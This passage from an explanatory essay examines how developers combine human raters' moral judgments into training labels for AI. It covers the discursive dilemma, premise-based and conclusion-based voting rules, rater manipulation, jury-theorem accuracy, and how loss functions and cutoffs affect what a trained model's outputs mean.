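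A simpler method, which Dietrich and List call the global plurality rule, adopts the judgment set that the most raters submit. In the panel of seven, three raters accept everything and no other set has more than two supporters, so the label is "wrong". In the panel of five, accepting only A ties with accepting only B. On a long list of questions, every rater may submit a different set, and the rule gives no guidance because all the sets tie.

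### The cost of computing the labels

The premise-based rule takes little computation, since the developer only counts votes and applies the linking rule. Finding the closest consistent judgment set can take much more, because the number of possible sets can double with each additional question.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* breaks the distance-based problem into simpler steps, which each test whether any consistent judgment set has at most K disagreements with the raters. Each result halves the range in which the minimum can lie. Ten questions and seven raters allow at most 70 disagreements, so seven steps are enough. However, each step belongs to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. The paper proves that the whole task is among the hardest that can be solved in a small number of such steps.

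The paper also shows how to write the problem for standard optimisation software. Each answer becomes a variable equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the promise case, three inequalities express the linking rule:

C ≤ A, C ≤ B, A + B ≤ C + 1.

The software then looks for values that satisfy these inequalities and keep the number of disagreements low.

Computing the result is rarely a problem for questions about a single case. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers, which a computer can check one by one. The number of possible rankings grows faster, from about 3.6 million for ten acts to more than two billion billion for twenty. Endriss and Grandi designed their rule to avoid this search by considering only the judgment sets that raters submitted. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, by Endriss, de Haan and colleagues,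 compares how much computation the main rules require.

### Raters who answer strategically

Giving up independence exposes a rule to dishonest answers, and Dietrich and List prove that this is hard to avoid. When an agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, no rule can prevent manipulation and also meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any profile of consistent raters.
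- It always gives complete and consistent labels.
- It treats raters equally.
- It is neutral between any two judgment sets that divide the group.

The unanimity rule for the promise case avoids manipulation by violating the last condition. A single rater who rejects all three propositions overrides everyone else if they all accept them, but a single rater who accepts all three doesn't override everyone else if they all reject them.

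The conclusion-based rule is safe from manipulation when there is only one conclusion, because a dishonest vote on that conclusion can only help the verdict the rater opposes. Supermajority rules are safe for a similar reason. The premise-based rule is safe if raters care only about the labels on the premises, but not if they care about the verdict.

A rater therefore has a reason to lie only if they care more about the verdict than about the premise they misreport. In the earlier example, rater 3's false report of an excuse changes the verdict to "not wrong", which rater 3 believes, but removes the label "no excuse", which rater 3 also believes. Two of the three labels contradict rater 3's honest views whether or not rater 3 lies.

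*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* assumes that raters want as many labels as possible to match their honest answers. It proves that deciding whether a rater can get more matches by lying under the premise-based rule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large agendas. The paper warns against relying on such results for protection in practice. With three questions, a rater can easily work out the best lie by hand.

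The distance-based rule can be more vulnerable to false votes than the premise-based rule, because it responds to the size of each majority. In the panel of seven, suppose one of the two raters who accept only A falsely denies A as well. The premise-based rule still labels the act "wrong", because A has four votes left. Under the distance-based rule, "accept all three" now ties with "accept only B", and the tie-breaking method may change the verdict. If both raters do this, A loses its majority and the label becomes "not wrong" under either rule.

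### Combining moral reasons from Reddit

The Reddit study by Munir and colleagues shows how much the details of a rule matter when a developer applies it to real disputes. Besides extracting each comment's answers on harm, intent, empathy and apology, the language model, GPT-5.1, scored the comment's quality from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical grounding, fairness and freedom from bias. These scores determined how much each answer counted:

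- For harm and intent, the weight was (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias.
- For empathy and apology, the weight was (ethical grounding + fairness) × freedom from bias.

Weights could therefore range from 2 to 50. Munir and colleagues then used a weighted maximum satisfiability solver, which finds the solution that obeys every hard constraint and has the lowest total penalty for the soft constraints it breaks.

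In this study, each comment contributed four soft constraints, one for each answer, and there were no hard constraints, so the solver only computed a separate weighted vote on each condition, which a spreadsheet could also do. A fixed decision tree expressing the rule described earlier then produced the verdict from those results. The method is therefore a premise-based rule with weighted votes, and the solver does not make its verdicts more consistent.

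The weights also don't protect a careful commenter from being outnumbered. Munir and colleagues give an example in which one expert has a weight of 50 and ten "trolls" have a weight of 5 each. The two sides tie at 50, and an eleventh troll would defeat the expert, but they conclude that the solver will favor the expert.

The solver would serve a purpose if the developer added each commenter's own verdict as a fifth soft constraint and the decision tree as a hard one. The result would be a weighted distance-based rule, which could still produce ties. In the earlier table of three raters who follow this decision tree, if all weights are equal and the verdict counts as one question, each rater's judgment set has six disagreements in total. The set that ends in "everyone at fault" also has six, although all three raters reject that verdict. Choosing a representative rater would at least exclude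 it.

Munir and colleagues present the 372 changed verdicts, 62% of the total, as departures from majority voting. But the original verdicts came from the top-scored comments, so the changes could have several sources: the difference between the top comment and the majority of comments, the quality weights, errors in reading the comments, and the decision tree.

The choice of posts makes the first of these especially likely to matter. Munir and colleagues measured how evenly the comments on each post were divided and kept only posts above a cut-off. For a post whose comments all said either "at fault" or "not at fault", the smaller side needed at least about 32% of the comments. On such divided posts, the top comment can easily come from the minority. The data would allow a more informative comparison between the majority of the commenters' verdicts, an unweighted vote on the four premises,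 and the weighted vote. The difference between the first two would show how often voting on the premises changes the majority's verdict.

Most of the changes were from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues suggest that better commenters notice what the poster has left out, and that early support for a poster influences later comments. The decision tree may also contribute, because it always assigns fault for intentional harm. In one post whose verdict changed this way, many commenters had excused the poster because of a sister's intrusive behaviour. None of the four questions covers provocation, so this excuse could affect the result only if the model recorded that there was no harm. The promise case would have a similar gap if raters judged whether the promise was binding but could not record that something excused breaking it.

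Munir and colleagues also had three human reviewers assess 50 of the posts without seeing the forum's verdict or the four extracted answers. The reviewers agreed with the method on 86%, which is some evidence in its favour. If the method had also changed 62% of the forum's verdicts on these 50 posts, the reviewers could have agreed with the forum on at most 52%. But with only 50 posts, the true rate of agreement with the method could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers were a fairly homogeneous group and that each post had only one review, so the study could not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another. In a separate check of 400 comments, human reviewers accepted the model's reading of 81%.

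## How to judge an aggregation rule: accuracy, reasons and fairness

For the panel of five, the premise-based rule labels the act "wrong" and the conclusion-based rule labels it "not wrong". Both rules give consistent labels, so a developer needs another way to choose between them. The developer might want the rule that is more likely to reach the correct answer, whose reasons people can check and challenge, or that is fairer to the raters.

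### If moral questions have correct answers

Suppose there are facts about whether the promise was binding, whether anything excused breaking it and whether breaking it was wrong. Besides the voting cycle, Condorcet discovered a result now called the jury theorem. It concerns an odd number of raters, n, who answer one yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability p of answering correctly, p is above one half, and one rater's success doesn't depend on another's. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single rater, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows:

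chance that the majority is right = Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If p is 0.7, this chance is 78% with three raters, 92% with eleven and over 99% with 101.

*Democracy and Argument* (Bovens and Rabinowicz) and *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List) apply the theorem to linked questions. Suppose each rater in the promise case has a 0.7 probability of being right about each premise, makes independent mistakes about A and B, and then derives C. If A and B are both true, a rater accepts C only by getting both premises right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is slightly worse than a coin toss, so adding raters makes a vote on C less accurate.

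The table gives the chance of a correct verdict on C. The first figure in each pair is for the conclusion-based rule and the second is for the premise-based rule.

| What is true | One rater | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the act was wrong) | 49% | 49% / 61% | 47% / 85% | 42% / over 99% |
| Only one of them (not wrong) | 79% | 89% / 83% | 99% / 93% | both over 99% |
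| Neither (not wrong) | 91% | 98% / 95% | over 99% / 99% | both over 99% |

When the act was wrong, the conclusion vote gets worse only slowly as raters are added, because each rater's 0.49 chance of being right is close to one half. With 1,001 raters, the vote would still be right 26% of the time. In List's example, raters are right about each premise with probability 0.65, so each rater accepts a true conclusion with probability 0.42, and a panel of 101 would accept it only about 6% of the time. Large conclusion votes become reliable too once accuracy on each premise passes about 0.71.

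### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the second and third rows of the table, the conclusion-based rule does better with three raters. Suppose the promise was binding but there was a good excuse. A single rater can then answer in four ways:

| The rater's view | Probability | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, excused (both right) | 0.49 | not wrong (correct) |
| Not binding, excused | 0.21 | not wrong (correct) |
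| Not binding, no excuse (both mistaken) | 0.09 | not wrong (correct) |
| Binding, no excuse | 0.21 | wrong (mistaken) |

The rater reaches the correct verdict with probability 0.79, which includes a 0.30 probability of reaching it while mistaken about at least one premise. A panel that votes on the premises can also get both wrong and still reach the correct verdict by luck, in which case the dataset will contain a correct verdict alongside two false labels.

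Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the premise-based rule is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If a majority of raters are right about both premises, then a majority is right about each premise. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities can be made up of different raters. If raters are right about each premise 70% of the time, a panel of three gets both premise labels right 61% of the time, but a majority of its members are right about both premises only 49% of the time. For a panel of eleven, the figures are 85% and 47%. These figures are the same whichever premises are true.

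If only the verdict matters, the comparison depends on how often the premises hold. Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that each premise is true in some fraction q of cases, independently of the other, and average each rule's accuracy over the possible combinations. The conclusion-based rule tends to be more accurate when panels are small, raters are less accurate and q is low, since a low q makes it more likely that raters reach the right verdict despite misjudging a premise. For three raters who are right 70% of the time, both rules are about 81% accurate when q is one half. With eleven raters, the premise-based rule is more accurate whenever q exceeds about 26%. Moral datasets often use three or five raters per item, so the conclusion-based rule's advantage in small panels has some practical relevance.

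List objects to using a single average of this kind. A medical test that always comes back negative is right about almost everyone if the disease is rare, but it is useless. A rule that labelled every act "not wrong" would likewise score well on a dataset with few wrong acts. List therefore measures separately how often a procedure accepts a true conclusion and how often it rejects a false one. By that standard, the conclusion-based rule's failure in the first row of the table matters however rare wrong acts are. A developer who tests a rule against known answers should report both rates.

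### When raters can tell that, but not why

These results assume that raters judge the premises well and derive the verdict from them. List also describes the reverse situation, in which people judge the conclusion more reliably than the premises. A space agency's experts may each have a better than even chance of noticing that a shuttle is unsafe, but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty component. If they vote on each component separately, every component may pass, and the agency would then declare the shuttle safe. A direct vote on the shuttle's safety would probably give the right answer.

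The promise case can have this structure. Suppose breaking the promise was not wrong, and 60% of a large panel recognize this but disagree about why. Half of them think the promise was not binding, and the other half think there was an excuse. The remaining 40% accept both premises and conclude that the act was wrong. Each premise then has 70% support, so the premise-based rule gives the mistaken verdict "wrong". This may well happen in ethics, where people can be sure about a case but unsure which principle explains it.

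The same premise totals could come from independent raters who are right 70% of the time, judging an act that really was wrong. A vote on C would then probably give the mistaken answer. The complete judgment sets can help tell the two situations apart. If mistakes about A and B are independent, about 9% of raters should reject both premises, whereas in the shuttle-like version nobody does. But a panel of eleven would contain only one such rater on average, so this check needs a large panel.

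List's general advice is to find the propositions on which raters are more often right than wrong, and use the votes on those to decide the rest.

### Doubts about competence, independence and moral truth

All of this depends on raters being right more often than not. If they are right only 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of 101 only 2%. Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that even people who believe in correct political answers may doubt that the public would be good at finding them, and may fear that caring about correctness leads to rule by a wise elite. The problem is worse for moral labels, because a developer rarely has an answer key to measure how often raters are right. Accuracy is much easier to check on premises that are partly factual than on whether an act was wrong. For example, a developer can write cases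 that settle whether a promise was made under threat, and check whether raters notice.

Raters' mistakes are also seldom independent. Dietrich and List point out that people share evidence, talk to one another and live in the same surroundings. Raters who read the same description of a case can all be misled by the same phrase, and copies of one language model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Bovens and Rabinowicz report that the jury theorem still holds when common opinion leaders have some influence, but not when their influence is overwhelming.

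The first of two results by Dietrich and List keeps the strong assumptions that raters are independent, equally reliable and more often right than wrong on every question, whatever the truth is. As raters are added, the accuracy of majority voting on every question then rises towards 100%. The chance of contradictory labels approaches zero, because the truth is consistent. A contradiction that persists in a very large panel therefore means that at least one assumption has failed. In the example with 0.7 accuracy, the reliability assumption fails for C when both premises are true.

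The second result assumes only that raters tend to be competent. Some cases may mislead them, as long as an accuracy below one half (such as 0.3) is never more likely than the matching accuracy above it (0.7). Larger panels are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches 100% if some cases are misleading. Suppose that raters have a 0.7 chance of being right about a premise in 80% of cases, and a 0.3 chance in the rest. A single rater is right 62% of the time, a panel of three 67%, and a very large panel 80%. If misleading details affect the two premises independently, a very large panel gets both right in only 64% of cases.

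There may also be no moral truth for raters to find. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some settings the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. But they observe that people who lose a vote often think the result is mistaken even though they accept the procedure as legitimate, which makes sense only if they are judging the result by some standard other than the vote. The mathematics requires only a correct answer that doesn't depend on the votes. A developer's written policy could supply one, and accuracy would then mean agreement with what the policy implies. Without such a standard, the figures in the tables measure nothing, and the choice of rule must rest on other grounds.

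### Making the group answer for its reasons

Pettit defends voting on the premises without relying on its accuracy. He starts from the idea that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. A government must interfere in some ways, such as by taxing people, so citizens need to be able to contest what it does. They can do this only if they know the reasons for a decision, can question them and can expect a fair hearing. Pettit extends the argument to workplaces and other organisations.

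A group can be challenged in this way only if it is "conversable", meaning that others can take its stated reasons at face value and hold it to them. Pettit compares a group that votes only on conclusions to a man who agrees that he should get a car and that a Volvo is the best car for him, yet decides against getting a Volvo. Nobody could reason with him. The result of such a vote depends partly on the reasons that majorities accept and partly on how much those majorities overlap, which, unlike a reason, is not something people can argue against.

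If a dataset labels a broken promise "wrong" because the promise was binding and the breach unexcused, a critic can offer evidence of an excuse, and if that changes the label on the premise, the verdict should change too. Under the conclusion-based rule, the critic has nothing so specific to dispute. Pettit adds that groups cannot escape the problem by never voting on reasons, because their accumulated decisions limit what they can consistently decide next. The same is true of a dataset whose earlier verdicts bear on new cases.

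A panel of raters who never meet may not be a group in Pettit's sense. His argument fits best when the panel resembles a committee that must apply someone else's criteria, which is one of his own examples. Raters who follow a developer's linking rule are in roughly that position, and the developer who publishes their labels can reasonably be expected to explain them. The argument is weaker if the panel is a sample of public opinion, since nobody expects survey respondents to defend the combined results.

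List describes a "minimal liberal" view that a group should decide only what to do and leave its reasons private. For example, people may agree to protect a natural habitat because it is beautiful, because it attracts tourists or because God created it. An atheist who supports protection might object to an official statement that gives the religious reason. Similarly, raters from different moral traditions may agree that an act was wrong but find any single explanation of the verdict alienating.

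### The cost to the raters

Pettit admits that a group that derives its conclusion from its votes on the premises may adopt one that most members reject. In the panel of five, four raters think the act was not wrong, but the label is "wrong". A developer who presents that label as the raters' view would mislead people.

With two premises and an odd number of raters, the premise-based rule at least produces a judgment set that some rater holds. Its labels on A and B each have majority support, and any two majorities share a rater. That rater accepts both labels and, being consistent, the verdict that follows from them. With three premises, this is no longer guaranteed. For example, if three raters each condemn an act on a different ground, none of them holds the judgment set that the rule produces.

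Pettit discusses a case in which a court must order a retrial if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds the first flaw, another finds the second and a third finds neither. A majority rejects each ground, but Pettit agrees it is plausible that the defendant should get a retrial. He thinks the judges can reach that result and still answer for their reasons as a group. They could revise one of their votes on the grounds, vote on the single question of whether there was either flaw, or dismiss a ground only if they reject it unanimously. His position is therefore broader than the premise-based rule. He mainly requires that the group's views fit together, and a group can meet that requirement by keeping the conclusion and giving up a premise.

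When majorities contradict each other, any rule that labels every question must overrule at least one of them. One way to be fair is to overrule the smallest majority possible. For the panel of five, the distance-based rule overrules the three raters who accept a premise, whereas the premise-based rule overrules the four who agree on the verdict.

All these rules count raters equally, so equal treatment gives no reason to choose one over another, and some people question whether equal counting is always fair. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to those who copy others. They leave open whether the democratic norms of voting apply to AI. When disagreement is deep, they also consider building separate systems for different groups, although this could divide people unnecessarily or lead to conflict between the systems.

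### Does aggregation settle moral disputes or hide them?

The same paper makes a general case for using social choice theory in AI alignment. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose deliberately how they combine conflicting feedback, and expect this to bring greater accuracy, fairer systems and broader public acceptance. In one of their proposals, a jury rather than a single evaluator ranks several responses to each prompt. A stated voting rule combines the rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result. In another, developers train a model to predict how different kinds of evaluators would rate a response, and then combine the predictions for a representative population.

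Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue against Conitzer and colleagues. They think many developers turn to public input to avoid taking sides in moral philosophy, and that this cannot work. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which rule combines them. Each of these is a moral choice, and developers may bury it inside a trained model where nobody can examine it.

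Baum and Slavkovik distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's judgments, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations for and against an act. They illustrate the second with a moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Three considerations matter. The child's nakedness counts in favour of removing the post and against leaving it up, and the photograph's historical importance does the reverse. Its public-domain status counts in favour of leaving the post up but is neutral on removal. Which options are permissible depends on how these considerations are combined. If an option needs two points in its favour, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

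The promise case contains both kinds of aggregation. The linking rule combines two moral considerations into a verdict, and the vote combines several people's views. Under the conclusion-based rule, each rater weighs the considerations privately, and the panel then votes on the verdict. Under the premise-based rule, the panel votes on each consideration, and the developer then combines the results. The discursive dilemma arises because the order of these two steps can change the verdict. Nobody can tell from the votes which order is correct, which supports Baum and Slavkovik's claim that choosing a rule is a moral commitment.

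Both sides nevertheless think that disagreement makes some form of social aggregation necessary, and both criticise methods that combine people's views without showing how. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject voting, but they want developers to state their assumptions, let others challenge them and revise them when necessary. Conitzer and colleagues don't claim that aggregation is morally neutral. They list questions that still need careful work, including who takes part, how to weigh their input and how much expertise should matter.

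Conitzer and colleagues differ from Baum and Slavkovik over how much formal theory can help a developer choose a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues look to it for desirable properties, such as resistance to dishonest votes or to distortion when two options are nearly identical. Baum and Slavkovik find those two properties fairly uncontroversial but think whether others are desirable depends on the moral setting. For instance, they doubt that it is always right to ignore who a rater is, since cultural background and experience can shape moral understanding. They also argue that individuals should make some decisions for themselves, without a vote. If someone wants a phone to block all nude images because they consider nudity wrong, the majority's view should not override that choice.

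Baum and Slavkovik are right that a theorem can't determine which aggregation rule to use, but developers can make their choice visible. If a developer publishes the raters' judgment sets, the linking rule and the voting rule, anyone can recompute the labels under a different rule and see which verdicts change. This exposes the moral commitment behind the choice far better than training a reward model on everyone's pooled answers, though the developer still needs a moral argument to justify that commitment.

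### Matching the rule to the aim

| Main aim | Rule it favours | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | Premise-based | Raters judge each premise well, and their mistakes are largely independent |
| Correct verdicts | Conclusion-based | Raters can tell whether an act was wrong better than they can tell why |
| Reasons that people can challenge | Premise-based, or a fixed order of questions | People agree on which questions are premises |
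| Verdicts that people with different reasons can share | Conclusion-based | Nobody needs labels for the reasons |
| Overruling as few answers as possible | Distance-based | Every question deserves the weight it gets |
| A set of views that somebody holds | Most representative rater | The questions belong to one linked group |
| No label that a large minority rejects | Supermajority | The dataset can have gaps |

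The choice of rule also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When a linking rule joins its premises with "and", as in the promise case, the premise-based rule labels an act "wrong" whenever the conclusion-based rule does, and sometimes when it doesn't. It therefore misses fewer wrong acts but mislabels more innocent ones. That suits labels that send cases to a human for review, but not labels that lead directly to a penalty. When the linking rule uses "or", the conclusion-based rule is the one that labels more acts "wrong".

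List uses three cases to show that identical votes can deserve different treatment. In each, any one of several grounds is enough to justify a conclusion, and three people all support the conclusion but each accepts a different ground. For whether a habitat deserves protection, List would put only that question to the vote. For whether to send a defendant to prison when each judge thinks the defendant committed a different crime, he would have the judges vote on the crimes first, because the court owes the defendant a legal justification and this reduces the risk of punishing an innocent person. For whether a defendant should get a retrial, he leans towards giving the conclusion priority, because wrongly refusing a retrial is worse than wrongly granting one.

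The choice of rule also depends on what the raters want. List reports that if raters care only about the verdict and vote strategically, the premise-based rule gives the same verdict as an honest vote on the conclusion. Anyone who thinks the act was not wrong has an incentive to reject both premises, whatever they believe about them. In the original panel of three, raters 2 and 3 would both do so, and the labels would become "not binding", "excused" and "not wrong". Most raters agree with that verdict, but both premise labels contradict what most of them believe. A developer who wants only verdicts from such raters may as well ask about the conclusion alone.

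A developer can use different rules for different parts of a dataset, as long as they assign a rule to each type of question before seeing the votes. They can then apply a second rule as a check. If the two rules give different verdicts on a question, the developer can mark the verdict as dependent on the rule, or ask more raters if the panel was too small to show how opinion is divided.

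## What a model trained on the aggregated labels represents

What a trained model's answers represent depends on whether it was trained on the majority labels, the vote shares or each rater's own verdicts, and on whether it can give contradictory answers.

Suppose the model reads a description of a case and one proposition about it, and returns a number between 0 and 1. In the promise case, its outputs for A (binding), B (no excuse) and C (wrong) are a, b and c. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers. A common choice is the log loss, which for an output q is −log q when the recorded answer is "yes" and −log(1 − q) when it is "no".

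Mathematics can show which outputs minimize the loss, but a real network may not reach that minimum. How trained models behave is therefore an empirical question.

### Majority labels and a flexible model

Call a model flexible if it can return any number for one question whatever it returns for the others. The majority labels in the promise case are yes, yes and no, so the total loss is

−log a − log b − log(1 − c).

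Each term contains only one output, so a flexible model can reduce each term separately. The total reaches its minimum of zero at a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The best fit therefore reproduces the contradictory majority set with complete confidence.

A model that follows the linking rule cannot match all of these labels. If the developer measures accuracy on test labels made in the same way, it will score worse than a model that reproduces the contradiction.

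### Vote shares and raw votes

The developer can instead keep the vote shares, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, as soft labels, or train on the nine raw votes as separate examples. Under the log loss both have the same best fit. If a share s of the raters accept a proposition and the model returns q, the average loss per vote is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is −s/q + (1 − s)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = s. The best fit in the promise case is therefore a = 2/3, b = 2/3 and c = 1/3.

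Squared error has the same best fit, but absolute error on raw votes does not. The average absolute error is s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q, which equals s + (1 − 2s)q. When s is above one half, this error falls as q rises, so the best output is 1. When s is below one half, the best output is 0. A flexible model trained on raw votes with absolute error would therefore return the contradictory majority set of 1, 1 and 0, even though the developer never took a majority vote.

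In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count the choice of loss function among the AI development decisions that can embed trade-offs between values. They argue that the people affected should have a say in such decisions, which a small number of developers now usually make. The choice between squared and absolute error can determine whether a model preserves disagreement among raters or replaces it with the majority's answer. Members of the public may well have a view on that, even if few have one on the error measures themselves.

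The difference between hard and soft labels also matters when a model cannot distinguish between several cases. By the same calculation, its best output under the log loss is the average of their labels. Suppose a fresh panel of five judges each case, drawn from the population in which 40% accept both premises, 20% accept only A, 20% only B and 20% neither. The majority label is "binding" in 68% of cases, "no excuse" in 68% and "wrong" in 32%, so a model trained on hard labels returns 0.68, 0.68 and 0.32.

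No group of consistent raters could have those vote shares. If 68% accept A and 68% accept B, then at least 36% must accept both, not 32%. Majority voting pushes each share away from 50%, here from 60% to 68% and from 40% to 32%. Larger panels increase the effect, and with 101 raters the outputs would be about 0.98, 0.98 and 0.02. A model trained on vote shares would return 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 on average, whatever the panel size.

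### Why shares from one panel fit together

Imagine picking one member of a panel at random. The chance that this rater accepts a proposition is equal to its vote share. If every rater has a complete and consistent judgment set, vote shares must therefore obey the laws of probability:

- Each rater accepts either p or not-p but not both, so the two shares add up to 1.
- If p implies q, everyone who accepts p also accepts q, so q's share is at least as large as p's.
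- If p and q are incompatible, nobody accepts both, so the share accepting one or the other is the sum of their shares.

In the promise case, the laws require that

c ≤ a, c ≤ b and a + b − 1 ≤ c.

The last inequality reflects the smallest possible overlap between the supporters of A and those of B.

Any three numbers between 0 and 1 that meet these conditions are the vote shares of some possible population. In that population, a share c accept both premises, a − c accept only A, b − c accept only B, and 1 − a − b + c accept neither. These four shares are never negative and add up to 1. The original panel's shares are only just coherent, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 is exactly 1/3.

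Dietrich and List (2018) stress in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* that vote shares behave like probabilities but mean something different. An output of 1/3 for C predicts that one rater in three would call the act wrong, not that the act has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. All three raters may be certain of their opposing views.

Soft labels also escape the impossibility theorems. The vote share can be calculated for any combination of votes, counts raters equally, depends only on the votes on the proposition in question and uses the same formula for every proposition. It can meet all these conditions because it doesn't have to be a yes or a no. List explains that the same holds when raters give probabilities instead of verdicts, since the average of coherent sets of probabilities is also coherent. He cites McConway's 1981 theorem that, on sufficiently rich agendas, only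 averaging, weighted or unweighted, meets conditions of this kind.

### What happens when a cutoff turns shares into answers

Many uses of a model require a yes or a no, such as deciding whether to remove a post. The obvious method is to answer "yes" whenever the output is above one half. Outputs of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 then become yes, yes and no, so the contradiction returns.

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is a similar problem. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. If a probability of 99% is enough for belief, a person should believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false.

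A panel of raters can have the same structure as the lottery, with each rater corresponding to one possible outcome. Suppose ten raters consider ten possible excuses for breaking a promise, and each accepts a different one and rejects the rest. Nine of the ten reject any given excuse, but all ten agree that there was a valid excuse.

In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn use this correspondence to derive an impossibility theorem that doesn't assume independence. It covers any "structural" rule, which may use all the vote shares and logical relations but ignores the propositions' meaning and order. If such a rule accepts "p and q" whenever it accepts p and accepts q, then for some panels of consistent raters it must either accept only unanimous verdicts or accept a contradiction.

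The promise case illustrates the proof. The three raters each hold a different view, so a structural rule has no basis for favouring any one view. Suppose the rule accepts A, which raters 1 and 2 support.

1. If raters 2 and 3 trade places, the supporters become raters 1 and 3, who are the supporters of B. The rule must therefore accept B.
2. If raters 1 and 3 trade places instead, the supporters become raters 2 and 3. They are the supporters of "exactly one of A and B is true", so the rule must accept that too.
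3. These three propositions cannot all be true, and the rule must also accept their conjunction, which is a contradiction.

The theorem requires an agenda rich enough to include combinations such as "exactly one of A and B". It also concerns panels that divide into equally large camps with different views. Douven and Romeijn reply that real groups may well divide in this way, and that it would be odd to demand unanimity only when they do. When the camps are unequal, a structural rule can adopt the view of the largest. In the panel of seven, this is the camp of three raters who accept everything, since two of the others accept only the first premise and two accept only the second. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that a cleverer formula will always convert vote shares into consistent answers. It doesn't count against rules that treat certain propositions as premises because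 of what they mean, and Douven and Romeijn also think such rules may be reasonable.

Dietrich and List argue in the opposite direction, from voting to belief. On richly connected agendas, no method can turn each share into a yes or a no using that share alone, always give complete and consistent answers, and leave unanimous panels' answers unchanged. Applied to the vote shares of any panel, such a method would be a voting rule that treats raters equally, because shares don't record who cast which vote. But the only voting rules that meet the other conditions on these agendas are dictatorships, which don't treat raters equally.

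If the developer allows gaps in the answers but still wants the model to accept everything its answers imply, the only cutoff left on such agendas is 1, as Dietrich and List show. The usual output formula of a neural network approaches 1 without reaching it, so the model would never accept anything.

Another proposal, by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, lets the cutoff vary from case to case. The cutoff is the probability of a proposition that stays more likely than not whatever compatible information one adds. If 55% of a population accept both premises, 20% accept only A, 20% accept only B and 5% accept neither, C qualifies as such a proposition. The cutoff can then be 0.55, and A, B and C all pass. In the original panel only propositions with unanimous support qualify, so the cutoff rises to 1 and the promise case gets no labels. The method keeps the answers consistent but gives up independence,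 because the support each proposition needs depends on the other shares.

A more modest aim is to avoid the most obvious contradictions. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, considers someone who adopts whatever beliefs have enough support from other people. He measures how blatant an inconsistency is by the size of the smallest contradictory set of beliefs. Accepting both p and not-p is more blatant than the three-way contradiction in the promise case, and a contradiction that takes a hundred beliefs to produce is much less blatant. If each belief needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, no set of k or fewer accepted beliefs can be contradictory.

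A cutoff just above 0.9 therefore rules out contradictions among any ten answers, however many questions the agenda contains. With eleven raters and eleven excuses, the model would still reject every excuse while accepting that one of them was valid, but a user would need all twelve answers to find the contradiction. This guarantee suits a general-purpose chatbot better than full consistency does, because nobody can list every moral question users might ask. But it applies to the exact shares from one panel, and a model output that is off by a few points can fall on the other side of the cutoff.

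### Shares from different panels

The proof that vote shares are coherent assumes that the same raters answer every question. Suppose one panel gives "binding" a share of 0.9, another gives "no excuse" 0.9, and a third gives "wrong" 0.5. If a single panel of consistent raters had given the first two shares, at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 of them would have to call the act wrong. A flexible model trained on these soft labels will return 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which no such panel could have produced.

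If the three outputs were prices for bets that each pay one dollar when the proposition is true, a trader could make a sure profit. The trader sells bets on A and B for 90 cents each and buys a bet on C for 50 cents, which leaves $1.30. If both premises are true, the trader pays out two dollars and collects one. If only one is true, the trader pays out one dollar, and if neither is true, nothing. The trader therefore keeps at least 30 cents in every case. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* explains that incoherent prices in a prediction market allow such profits, and that the resulting trades tend to remove the incoherence. Nothing in ordinary training puts similar pressure on a model's outputs.

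The shares can break the condition a + b − 1 ≤ c even when all the panels come from the same population. Suppose a population is equally divided among the views of the three original raters, and three separate random panels of three people each are drawn from it, one to judge A, one B and one C. Their shares will break the condition about 38% of the time. Larger panels don't help here, because a + b − 1 exactly equals c in the population itself, so any sampling error in the wrong direction breaks the condition. As the panels grow, the figure approaches 50%.

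*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out a related problem with majority labels for hate speech, which can conflict when different annotators judge different sentences containing the same phrase.

A developer could repair incoherent shares by moving them to the nearest coherent ones. For shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the nearest by squared error are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. This changes the moral verdict from an even split on whether the act was wrong to a majority for "wrong".

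### A model that can give only consistent answers

The developer might instead build the linking rule into the model, so that its output for each case must be one of the four permitted rows of answers. Training then pushes the model toward the row with the fewest errors.

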